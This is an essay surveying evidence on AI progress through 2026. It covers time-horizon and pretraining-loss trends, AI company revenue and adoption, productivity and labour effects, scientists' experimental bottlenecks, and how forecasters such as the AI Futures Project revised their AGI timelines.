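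A straight line through several years of data can hide sudden jumps. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic introduced in spring 2026, was well above the capability trend. As of mid-2026, later models had improved from that higher level at about the earlier pace.

The proposed explanation is that pretraining happens in steps. A larger pretraining run takes months and is expensive, so companies do one only occasionally and refine the resulting model in between. Ability rises sharply when they switch to the new model, then more gradually until the next one. Someone who tries every release would therefore see one startling model followed by several modest improvements, even if the average pace never changed.

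Whether Mythos was a one-time jump or the start of faster progress affects how soon models will reach a given level of ability. If that level is three years away at the current pace, a jump worth six months of progress leaves two and a half years, while a lasting doubling of the pace leaves one and a half. The two are hard to tell apart because few models have been released since Mythos.

Evidence published in November points to both a jump and faster improvement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The commenter dprkay redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fitted the data well. METR had ruled out a jump with no change in slope, so the mid-2026 account was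 probably too simple.

nostalgebraist offers another interpretation. On Epoch's index, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, but neither company has sped up twice. Anthropic may simply have begun large-scale training of reasoning models later than OpenAI. That would be a single change of pace, with no reason to expect another soon. Many people attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI helping with the research, in which case it could continue, but they did not explain OpenAI's earlier one that way, because agents in 2024 were not good enough.

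### Pretraining loss

On 22 November OpenAI published a measurement that doesn't depend on any choice of tasks. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, released the record of its pretraining loss since GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining and before any reinforcement learning. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities the model gave to the *n* words or word fragments that actually came next, then

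loss = −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. OpenAI tested its models on its own code, which it had kept out of their training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI calculated loss exactly as above, the typical probability these models gave to the right continuation rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70.

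Two days later, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws predict a slowdown, because each further equal reduction in loss should need a larger multiple of computing power than the last. At the new rate, loss would fall from 0.76 to Pachocki's range in about five or six months.

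This partly supports those who said in 2024 and 2025 that pretraining had stopped producing gains. OpenAI's progress from pretraining had slowed almost to a stop. But Cal Newport was wrong to infer that pretraining would produce no more large leaps. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the data as rare evidence from inside a company that pretraining still works.

The commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the sudden break has an ordinary explanation. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it succeeded around March 2026, with a model code-named Spud, it could apply two years of accumulated research and unused computing power at once. gw thinks any other explanation has to improve on this one, and criticizes METR for omitting it. If gw is right, the steep fall was largely catching up, which can't go on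 for long.

A sevenfold acceleration in pretraining did not make models improve seven times as fast. Users should have noticed such a change, and it should have appeared in benchmarks, but neither happened. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, reports that neither Epoch's index nor METR's own capability index has a break in early 2026. Estimates of the acceleration itself range from about four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

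In an informal note published by METR on 5 December, three of its researchers hypothesized that models also differ in how well they use a longer answer. A model that gains more from extra reasoning can improve on benchmarks while its loss hardly changes. They also suggested that the balance between this ability and pretraining has varied among OpenAI's models, so progress may have come alternately from each.

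Anthropic's experience fits this. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) released the company's loss curve on 4 December. According to Techkoll, Kaplan wrote that large-scale reinforcement learning had greatly improved Anthropic's models on measures such as Epoch's index, with almost no change in loss. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change was less dramatic than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

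In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much improvement loss fails to capture. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, newer ones scored higher on Epoch's index than older ones with the same loss. Scores at a given loss rose about half as fast as those of the best downloadable reasoning models (52%, with a range of 35% to 75%). It is uncertain whether this holds for the leading companies' models.

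### Did companies buy the gains of 2025 with computing power?

The philosopher Toby Ord argued that most of the gains from reasoning models came from inference scaling, which means using more computation to answer each question. He separated the improvement in answers of the same length as before from the improvement that came from writing much longer ones, and found that longer answers accounted for more of the gain. Because they also make every question cost more, Ord expected the gains to become expensive. He observed that the hourly costs of some models were approaching those of people.

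*Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, disagrees. Redwood compared how fast costs and time horizons grew on METR's tasks. If costs grew faster, agents would be losing their price advantage over people. Redwood found instead that the cost of running the models stayed near 3% of what a person would cost for the same work.

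Both findings can be true. If a programmer costs $100 an hour, 3% of that cost is $3 for a one-hour task and $36 for a 12-hour task. The bill for the hardest task a model can do has then risen twelvefold, but so has the value of the work. This weakens Ord's conclusion that the models' growing use of computing power makes the progress hard to sustain, though he is right that they use far more of it. The doubling time also did not lengthen in 2026. However, Redwood's 3% leaves out the cost of having people check the agent's work.

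### Do the hours mean what they seem to mean?

METR's chart is one of the most widely shared in AI, and people often take it to mean that models will soon replace much of the professional workforce. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic because they are self-contained and much tidier than most jobs.

METR agrees, and says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do eight hours of a professional's ordinary work. But Kwa and colleagues checked whether progress was slower on messier tasks. They rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the environment changed while the agent worked. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate. The tasks were still fairly tidy, so this doesn't rule out slower progress on real jobs.

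Newer evidence suggests that METR's chart may overstate the length of the tasks that models can do in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026), an author and investor, used data that OpenAI and Google had published on their own employees' use of AI to estimate how long a task models could do with 80% reliability. The estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates for the same models based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

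Part of this gap may exist because the people METR pays to do the tasks are skilled but new to the code. On some of METR's own routine software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. By that ratio, a task that takes a newcomer 27 hours would take a maintainer between 1.5 and 5.5 hours. If OpenAI's figures reflect how long its own staff would need, the same effect would shrink Naam's 33-fold gap to roughly twofold to sevenfold.

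It would not explain why the gap is growing. Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than METR's chart would predict. This is the best evidence so far that models improve more slowly at real work than at clean tasks, but it covers only four months at one company. Naam also had no METR measurements for these models, so their horizons are estimates from Epoch's index.

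The human completion times are also open to doubt, because METR ignores people's failed attempts and bases some of the times on only a few people or an expert's guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results in several ways. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the times could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because an error that affects every task equally shifts all the horizons by the same factor and doesn't change their growth rate.

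An error in task times that grows with task length would change the trend. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best people, which would make those tasks look too short and recent progress look too slow. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data. The November update added longer tasks, which solved the problem of the test having too few hard ones, but most of the completion times for the new tasks are estimates. If METR's staff overestimate how long such tasks take, progress in 2026 will look faster than it was.

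### A scale for ability

The researcher Gregory Lewis objects more generally that capability has no natural scale. A higher score is good evidence that one model is better than another, but not of how much better. A small rise on a benchmark could reflect a huge improvement or a trivial one. Points on Epoch's index are like IQ points, whose spacing depends on the statistician's assumptions. Nobody knows whether equal distances on the chart represent equal amounts of progress, which we would need to know to tell whether progress is accelerating.

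The same difficulty applies to METR's measurements in hours, though they seem to be an exception. The table shows how often a model would complete an eight-hour task as its horizon keeps doubling, calculated from the earlier curve.

| Time horizon | Success on eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 14% |
| 2 hours | 23% |
| 4 hours | 36% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 64% |
| 32 hours | 77% |
| 64 hours | 86% |

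If the length of the tasks that AI models can complete doubles at regular intervals, progress is steady when measured in doublings but accelerates when measured in hours. An employer whose tasks each take eight hours would see progress speed up and then slow down.

Doublings may also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimates, from data on 228 tasks and 26 models, how difficulty for AI increases with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly increased between two and 30 minutes, and rose fairly evenly outside that range. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. This makes the recent doublings more impressive than those between two and 30 minutes.

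Lewis's objection applies most strongly to claims of gradual acceleration, because the acceleration can disappear on another scale. An abrupt change of pace is more likely to remain, because any smooth rescaling stretches the periods just before and after it by about the same amount. The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss would therefore show up on almost any scale, if the measurements are close enough together to locate it. Practical thresholds also avoid the problem, since an employer who needs 99% reliability on a particular job can test each new model on it and record the date when one passes.

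## Revenue, adoption and productivity data

AI models can improve on almost every test without changing the economy much. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) explains his remark that models were becoming impressive as fast as the optimists had predicted, but useful only as fast as the sceptics had predicted. He thinks firms are holding back on adoption because models can't learn on the job.

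Patel describes a dinner with a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only resembled one. An AI researcher at the table said this was a textbook problem and they could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks the researcher missed the point, because every laboratory prepares its slides differently and the biologist does many other small tasks that change from day to day. Building a training program for each task would take more work than it saved, whereas a person can learn each one from a few words of correction.

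Others attribute the gap to slow diffusion, which Patel dismisses as "cope". He argues that an AI that matched a person should be easier to hire than a person. It could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes, and a firm that found a good one could copy it instead of risking a bad hire. Companies also hire people all the time without reorganizing first. Patel adds that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so firms would pay trillions for models that could do the same work.

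### Slow diffusion and the J-curve

Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton researchers who questioned whether GPT-4 had got worse, set out the opposing view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. A new method has to become a product, people have to start using it, and organizations have to change how they work. Better models speed up only the start of this process. Factories gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after factories had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

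Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against measuring adoption by counting users. About 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, explains why a useful technology can at first seem to make firms less productive. Suppose 100 workers produce $20 million worth of goods a year. Ten of them then spend a year working out new procedures for using AI, and output falls to $18 million. Statisticians record a 10% drop in productivity because they don't count the procedures as something the firm produced. If the ten return to their old work and the procedures raise output to $23 million, statisticians record a 28% rise, although the previous year's work produced part of that gain. The paper estimates that American productivity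 in 2017 would have been 15.9% above the official figure if statisticians had counted this kind of hidden investment in computers and software.

In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies to an earlier essay in which Patel made a similar case. Patel compared instructing a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and leaving written notes for the next one. Mowshowitz answers that the notes can be very long, that the same student can try again as often as necessary, and that firms can build tools to work around the weakness. He also finds the comparison with employees unfair, because firms and schools spend years training a person and many employees cost more than they earn for a long time. Hardly anyone, he argues, has put that much effort into fitting a model to one job.

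Mowshowitz thinks firms are sensible not to make the effort, because the next release may make it unnecessary. If so, rapid progress delays adoption, and models would keep becoming more useful for years even if they stopped improving. Patel thinks they would not transform the economy without further progress. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Mowshowitz quotes, agrees with Patel on this but doubts that the inability to learn on the job is usually the obstacle. In software, he thought the agents of the time failed mainly because they were confused or bad at working on their own.

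### How to tell the explanations apart

If missing abilities are holding firms back, use of a model should level off once people have found out what it can do, and overall use should rise again when a better model appears. If firms need time to reorganize, use of the same model should keep growing for years. Companies replace their models too often for anyone to observe either pattern clearly.

New firms offer another test because they have no old procedures to change. If the diffusion account is right, they should do far more with AI than their established competitors, whereas on Patel's account they should run into the same limits. The Stockholm café is a very small example in Patel's favour, since it was a new business and its agent still bought eggs that the café had no way to cook.

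The two causes can also be hard to separate within a firm. A model that makes unpredictable mistakes needs more checks and procedures, so outsiders may blame a slow organization when the problem is an ability the model lacks.

### Revenue in 2026

Revenue is the fastest-moving evidence. Anthropic's figures come from its filing for a stock market listing, as reported in Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). OpenAI is still private, and its figures come from an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). OpenAI's two earlier figures in the table are calculated from the growth rates.

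| Company | Third quarter 2025 | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 | Growth over the last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.4 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion | 47% |
| OpenAI | About $3.5 billion | About $6.8 billion | $10 billion | Nearly 50% |

Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that businesses are always slow to adopt a new technology. It also casts some doubt on Patel's prediction that models would start earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, after significant progress on continual learning. Together, the two companies already earn at a rate of about $108 billion a year, though continual learning has not arrived. However, Patel exempted coding from his argument, and revenue could grow a great deal from programmers alone.

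Patel also wrote that AI companies' revenue was about 10,000 times too small for models that could do knowledge work, which was an exaggeration even then. OpenAI's annual revenue rate at the end of 2025 was about $20 billion, judging by PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026), and Anthropic's was $9 billion. If knowledge workers earn $20 trillion, they earned about 700 times the two companies' combined revenue. By the third quarter of 2026, the ratio was less than 200. That gap is still enormous and supports his view that models can't yet replace most knowledge workers.

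Anthropic's revenue growth has slowed. Revenue rose 144% in the second quarter, but in the third it grew by a smaller percentage and added fewer dollars. Even without price cuts and discounts, which reduced revenue by about $600 million, third-quarter growth would have been only about 52%.

OpenAI's revenue may have stopped growing. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that annual revenue was running at about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's target. The *Wall Street Journal*, which first reported the story, partly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2. But that model came out only in November, so it can't explain the lack of growth in October. Google's Neon was also taking customers from competitors. A firm that has built its work around agents can change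 suppliers quickly, so one company's lost sales don't show that demand for AI has weakened.

These annual figures need care because companies don't all calculate them the same way. A run rate is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve (Willison, 2026). *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI instead combines subscription revenue with a projection of how much customers will use its products.

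In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion, well above the figure later reported for the same time. At that rate, OpenAI would have earned $5.8 billion in September, leaving only $4.2 billion of the quarter's total for July and August together. But its reported August rate implies more than $3 billion a month. The lower figure therefore fits better, unless the two reports measured different things.

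### What customers get for their money

Revenue measures what customers pay, which can differ greatly from what they gain. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from charges for the amount of text its models process. These charges are better evidence of use than subscriptions that people might forget to cancel. But an agent that fails at a task four times and succeeds on the fifth attempt earns its maker more than one that succeeds immediately. Price cuts lower revenue while leaving customers better off.

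Spending by large repeat customers is somewhat better evidence that AI is worth the price. By April 2026, more than 1,000 businesses were spending at least $1 million a year on Claude, according to The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Revenue Run Rate Surpasses $30 Billion as Enterprise Demand Accelerates*. But some may be experimenting, and others copying their competitors. The METR trial with experienced programmers showed that even people who use AI all day can be wrong about whether it saves them time.

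Measured rates of AI adoption depend heavily on how the survey question is worded. Until late 2025, the US Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and about 10% said they did. When it asked instead about use in any part of the business, the share rose to about 17%. In such a survey, a firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that has handed most of its programming to agents.

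An Anthropic study of 207,049 research sessions, summarized in Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), found that scientists used Claude most where it already performed well, and less on the problems they considered hardest. In the OpenAI study *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) examined messages from 1,819 academic scientists using ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. These patterns fit Patel's explanation better than slow diffusion, because an individual scientist can try a model on any problem without waiting for an organization to change. But the scientists in the OpenAI study had joined a special plan for researchers, so they were probably keener on AI than most.

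### Productivity and young workers' jobs

If AI were already making the whole economy much more efficient, output per hour should be rising unusually fast. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026) reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* that output per hour in American nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. This growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years.

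AI could be an excellent purchase for the firms that use it and still be hard to find in national figures, which also move with interest rates, trade and the business cycle. The two companies' combined quarterly revenue rose by about $22 billion over the year, while the American economy produces around $8 trillion a quarter. If all their customers were American and each extra dollar they spent on AI brought three dollars of additional output, total output would rise by roughly 0.8%. Many of the customers are abroad, so the contribution to American output at that rate of return would be smaller.

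Total output can mislead in the other direction. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the same quarter, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Axios, November 2026). The government had revised its estimate upwards partly because of business investment in AI. Building a data centre adds to output during construction, whether or not the computers later prove useful.

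The J-curve is also difficult to test with these data, because it can explain ordinary productivity growth now and would explain rapid growth later. A better test would be to follow individual firms, measure how much they spent on reorganizing, and check whether the firms that spent more eventually became more productive than similar firms using the same models.

Studies disagree on how much AI has affected young workers' employment. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but without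 a discernible fall in total headcount. *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026) reports that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and that youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

The American result fits Patel's argument in one respect. New graduates know textbook material but have little experience of a particular workplace, so a model that can't learn on the job is a closer substitute for them than for their older colleagues. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors suggested something similar in a 2025 paper. But the French decline began around the time ChatGPT came out, before any model could have replaced many workers, so at least the early part probably had other causes. Firms, especially in technology, had also hired unusually many people after the pandemic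 and may have needed fewer afterwards.

### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

The clearest sign of a bottleneck moving comes from science. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, September 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, included a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day. On average, they reported that it saved them almost seven hours a week.

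About 41% of respondents said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said the main obstacle in their work had shifted to a later stage over the past two years. Sina's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), an account in Chinese, reports that 24% named physical experiments and data collection as their main constraint, the highest share for any stage. The share was 30% in the physical sciences and engineering.

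Sina illustrates the problem with a hypothetical research group that has ten worthwhile ideas a month and can test eight. If AI raises the number of ideas to 100 but the number of tests only to ten, the group gets 25% more results and adds 90 ideas a month to its backlog. Laboratory testing limits the group's output, as the slowest step did in the earlier weak-link arithmetic.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes the microbiologist José Penadés, whose team spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. Before the team published its answer, he put the question to an AI agent, and within two days it ranked the same explanation first out of five. Having that idea at the start would have saved the team years, but they would still have had to do the experiments that showed it was right.

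Checking AI's work uses up some of the time that AI saves. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* quotes Codreanu's figures, which show that among scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. More reliable models could reduce the checking, but in biology, checking a prediction often means doing the experiment.

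The survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may contain too many frequent AI users, and the time savings are the scientists' own estimates. The backlogs could have grown partly because research budgets shrank. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study did not examine the quality of the waiting hypotheses. If most are poor, a longer list is hardly progress, and scientists have the extra work of choosing among them.

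Neither side of the diffusion debate quite predicts this result, because these scientists have adopted AI quickly, and a model that learned on the job would still have to wait for cells to grow. The delay may also be changing what they study. Nearly half said AI encouraged them to choose safer, more incremental projects, which already have plenty of data and results that are easier to check.

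## How forecasters changed their dates, and how well they did

Forecasters moved their expected dates for AGI closer after the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024, pushed them back during 2025, and moved them closer again in 2026.

In March 2025, near the first peak of optimism, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" (systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines) in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* said that no other AI company was known to have an official date for AGI, and was sceptical of Anthropic's.

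Forecasts on Metaculus, a site that combines its users' predictions, then moved later. At the start of 2025 its users expected strong AGI in July 2031. By January 2026 they expected it in November 2033, according to Wiblin. Over that year, the expected wait grew from six and a half years to nearly eight.

The best-documented revisions come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon becomes far more capable than people. The group forecasts three milestones:

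- An automated coder is AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A superhuman AI researcher is AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
- Top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group treats this as AGI.

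### Later dates in 2025

Not everyone who wrote *AI 2027* expected its events in 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing the scenario. (A forecaster thinks the event is equally likely to happen before or after their median date.) The group kept the scenario in 2027 partly because he still considered it the single most likely year. His co-authors' medians were in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

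One of them, Eli Lifland, had a median forecast of 2031 for AGI. He moved it to 2033 in July 2025, after the group corrected its forecasting model and METR found that AI had slowed experienced programmers down. In November he moved it to 2035 because of early results from a new model. Wiblin reports that the group's first model had left out the growing difficulty of improving AI. If each advance is harder than the last, companies may need more and more help from AI just to keep progress at the same speed. Including this difficulty moved the group's dates one to two years later.

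News reports presented the change as a dramatic retreat. *The Guardian*'s headline said a leading expert had delayed the timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project said this and other articles contained substantial errors. Anyone who mistook the scenario's dates for the authors' median forecasts would have overestimated the change.

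ryan_greenblatt, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, revised his forecast in August 2025, just after GPT-5 came out. At the start of the year he had given a 25% chance that AI would be able to do all AI research by the start of 2029, and a 50% chance by the start of 2033. He lowered these to about 15% and 45%.

He based the change mostly on measurements. He had thought it plausible that models would reach a time horizon of eight hours by then, but GPT-5's was a little over two. He also worked backwards from the 2029 date. Full automation by that date would probably require models that could do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. To get there, time horizons would have to double every 96 days, but he expected them to double about every 170. When a reader asked whether he was overreacting to one model, he replied in a comment on Redwood Research's site that the change was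 not mostly due to GPT-5, and that the release had prompted him to write up what he had learned during the year.

### Earlier dates in 2026

By early 2026 the evidence had begun to point toward faster progress. In January, Cotra predicted a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours. By early March her guess had risen to more than 100 hours, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once.

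In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. They cited measurements and their own impressions of Opus 4.6.

Wiblin's two reviews show the same change. In January he said he would be "pretty shocked" if AI did all AI research in 2027. He could imagine it in 2028 and thought it would start to be plausible in 2029 or 2030. In July he shifted each of these dates about a year earlier and described the January review as possibly the worst-timed thing he had ever published. He had changed his mind because of useful agents, rapid revenue growth, Anthropic's reports that AI was speeding up its research, Claude Mythos's jump in ability, and Redwood's finding that inference scaling cost less than he had thought. AI's poor results in running businesses suggested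 slower progress, and he still saw a real chance that progress would take until the mid-2030s.

In August the AI Futures Project published new median dates for the arrival of the automated coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. The forecasters were far from certain. Lifland, for example, gave a 10% chance that it would arrive before June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

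Less than three months later the group changed its mind again, mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On 10 November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In their August model, the chance of this was less than 4% even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three.

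Lifland and his co-authors all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028. This was a large change for Lifland, who in August had not expected even an automated coder, an easier milestone, until 2030.

Other well-known forecasters also changed their forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Dwarkesh Patel, who had argued that models could not transform the economy without learning on the job, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who works for the US government, wrote in March that timelines of one to four years were consistent with existing trends. In November he said AI might take over within six to twelve months.

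Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people are revising their dates too quickly. Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings at first, but objects that they concern only the automation of AI research. People with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from automated AI research to AI that outperforms experts at everything.

### What kind of evidence moved them

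The table classifies the main revisions. A measurement is a result that others could check, an impression is a forecaster's own sense of how good the models are, and a correction is a change to the forecasting method.

| Date | Forecaster | Change | Main kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Lifland | AGI: 2031 to 2033 | Correction and measurement |
| August 2025 | Greenblatt | AI research fully automated by the start of 2029: 25% to 15% | Measurement |
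| November 2025 | Lifland | AGI: 2033 to 2035 | Correction |
| March 2026 | Cotra | Time horizon at the end of 2026: 24 hours to over 100 | Measurement |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder: late 2029 to mid-2028 | Measurement and impression |
| July 2026 | Wiblin | AI research fully automated: about a year earlier | Mostly measurement |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder: mid-2028 to November 2027 | Correction, using new measurements |
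| November 2026 | Lifland and co-authors | Superhuman AI researcher: now likely in 2027 | Measurement, partly a guess |

Measurements appear in almost every row, so these forecasters were not just following the public mood. Corrections also explain much of the move to later dates in 2025. Those corrections could have come in any year, and would have been just as necessary if GPT-5 had been a great success. Metaculus users did not have to give reasons, so nobody knows how much disappointment affected them.

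But the measurements leave a lot to judgement. In August the group's favourite method used coding uplift, or how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. If *u* is the uplift today, *U* is the uplift that corresponds to an automated coder, and *u* − 1 doubles every *d* months, then

months remaining = *d* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated that *u* was 2, *U* was 20 and *d* was five months, which gives about 21 months, or May 2028. The result depends heavily on *u*. In METR's trials with programmers, *u* was between 1.04 and 1.2, but Anthropic's employees put it at 4 on average in a survey. With Kokotajlo's other numbers, a *u* of 1.2 gives May 2029 and a *u* of 4 gives September 2027. The survey average could easily be too high, because the programmers in METR's first trial overestimated how much AI helped them.

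In the same August update, the AI Futures Project also made predictions from time horizons and from AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave similar dates, which made him slightly more confident. This agreement is reassuring only if the methods could have disagreed. He says he guessed the settings before seeing the results, which helps, but he chose them all with the same general view of AI, which could have made the dates similar.

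### How accurate earlier forecasts were

In 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which forecasters competed for prizes by predicting scores on four benchmarks. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the best model at the time scored 6.9%. The combined forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%, but the actual score was 50.3%, about what the forecasters had expected for 2025. They also underestimated progress on a broad test of knowledge, were nearly right about recognizing actions in videos, and overestimated progress in making image recognition resistant to deliberate tampering.

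Long-range forecasts also underestimated the pace of AI progress. Cotra's 2020 forecast, known as Bio Anchors, compared the computing power needed to train transformative AI with that of the human brain and other biological processes. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes later calculations that moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043. It also cites a 2025 review by John Crox, which found that Cotra underestimated the annual growth in effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms.

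At the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked several hundred people to predict benchmark scores and AI companies' revenue for the end of the year. Epoch AI later reviewed the results and found that the benchmark forecasts were close to right on average, but the revenue forecasts were far too low. This is some evidence against the view that models impress people on tests and then prove useless at work, because customers spent much more than forecasters had expected in a year when many observers were disappointed.

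The AI Futures Project has graded *AI 2027* several times. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so a year of the story took about 18 months. The estimate rose to 75% in July and to between 70% and 90% in August. These figures depend on the averaging method. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories would have made the February estimate 75%.

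The results were also uneven, which a single average hides. In the February grading, revenue was 80% of what the scenario had predicted, while AI's contribution to the speed of software research was 17%. By November the group thought AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. Either AI's contribution to research grew extremely fast in nine months, or at least one of the estimates was badly wrong.

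*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic. Todd suggests that a reader would have done fairly well by expecting what company leaders promised in six months to take six to 18 months.

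This rule comes from one period in which progress sped up, and the most optimistic forecasters do best in such periods. Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 will soon provide another test.

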